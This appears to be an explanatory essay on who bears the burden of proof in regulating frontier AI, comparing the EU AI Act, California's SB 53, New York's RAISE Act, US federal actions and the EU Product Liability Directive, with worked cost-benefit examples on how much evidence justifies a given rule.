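European law gives an outside authority the most power to judge a developer's evidence. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is capable enough to pose systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The developer can avoid this classification only with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of persuasion, because the classification stands if the European Commission still has doubts.

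Developers of these models must test them and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks "acceptable". The developer must usually also have independent experts test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified testers.

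Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. Before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission bears the burden of proof at that stage, but it doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous. The EU AI Act sets no probability for such a concern, but a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe could reasonably qualify.

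California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their assessments when they release new models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was "reasonable under the circumstances".

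SB 53 sets no maximum acceptable risk. If a company honestly reports that its new model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its framework permits releases at that level, the law does not forbid the release. But a company that promised in its framework to stay below 0.1 percent would break the law by releasing the same model, so companies have a reason to promise little or to use vague words.

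Company policies and the law depend on each other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, but it says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In California, the state therefore enforces standards that the companies wrote for themselves.

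New York came closer to setting a standard of its own. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that test much as it applies negligence law, by comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

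The US federal government has no published standard either, but it has stopped a release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and the models did not return until July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls this a licensing system in practice. Without a published standard, developers can't know how much evidence the government requires, and the public can't judge whether it requires too much or too little.

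The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred. It covers products, now expressly including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient claims that AI software in an insulin pump caused an overdose, the patient must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. Demougin and Fluet would recommend this rule for a party that probably holds the missing evidence.

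If the technology's complexity still leaves the patient with "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume either one once the patient shows it is "likely". The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The presumption could greatly reduce what a patient has to prove in Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced, but it may change little where the standard is already more likely than not. The directive should make manufacturers more careful about ordinary injuries, but it cannot do much to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt them.

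### How much evidence governments need before they regulate

All these rules apply once a government has decided to act. Many disputes are about whether it should act, and people who want a new rule have to persuade legislators that the danger is real. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

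In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Researchers can document a biased hiring tool much more easily than a slow change in society or a disaster that has never happened. AI companies also control much of the evidence and can choose what to study and publish. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with those the tobacco industry made around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry made around 1985 to delay regulation.

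The historical comparison is weaker than it seems because both industries' products turned out to be harmful. A fair test would also include technologies that frightened people but proved safe. The point about missing evidence is stronger. Suppose lawmakers think there is a 10 percent chance that a type of AI system is dangerous, and that if it is, there is only a 20 percent chance that public evidence of the danger would exist by now. Finding no such evidence should lower their estimate of the chance of danger only to about 8 percent.

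Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more favourable to evidence-based policy than Casper and colleagues, but both groups want governments to help create the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues write that policy can encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study AI risks.

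The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition warns that governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend particular policies. The dilemma has no single solution because the evidence needed depends on how burdensome a rule would be and how much harm it would prevent.

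Suppose a danger would cause $100 billion of harm if it is real. A reporting rule that costs $50 million and prevents 1 percent of the harm is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 5 percent. A long moratorium that costs $50 billion and prevents 90 percent of the harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 56 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify the reporting rule but not the moratorium, so a demand for "enough evidence to regulate" is unclear unless it specifies the regulation.

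Reporting rules can also be worth having when they prevent nothing directly. Suppose the chance of danger is 10 percent, far too low to justify the moratorium. If a reporting rule gave lawmakers a 50 percent chance of learning about a real danger in time, they could impose the moratorium only when such a danger was reported. This would have a 5 percent chance of saving $40 billion, for an average saving of $2 billion, or 40 times the cost of the rule. SB 53 makes the most sense as a rule of this kind. Its value depends on whether companies investigate dangers they would rather not find and whether lawmakers are willing to act on the reports.

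Industry proposals now go further than disclosure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to establish agreed safeguards now and strengthen them later, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good". OpenAI has also proposed that all leading developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. That would put the burden of persuasion on developers and weaken the excuse that a rival would go ahead anyway. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass.
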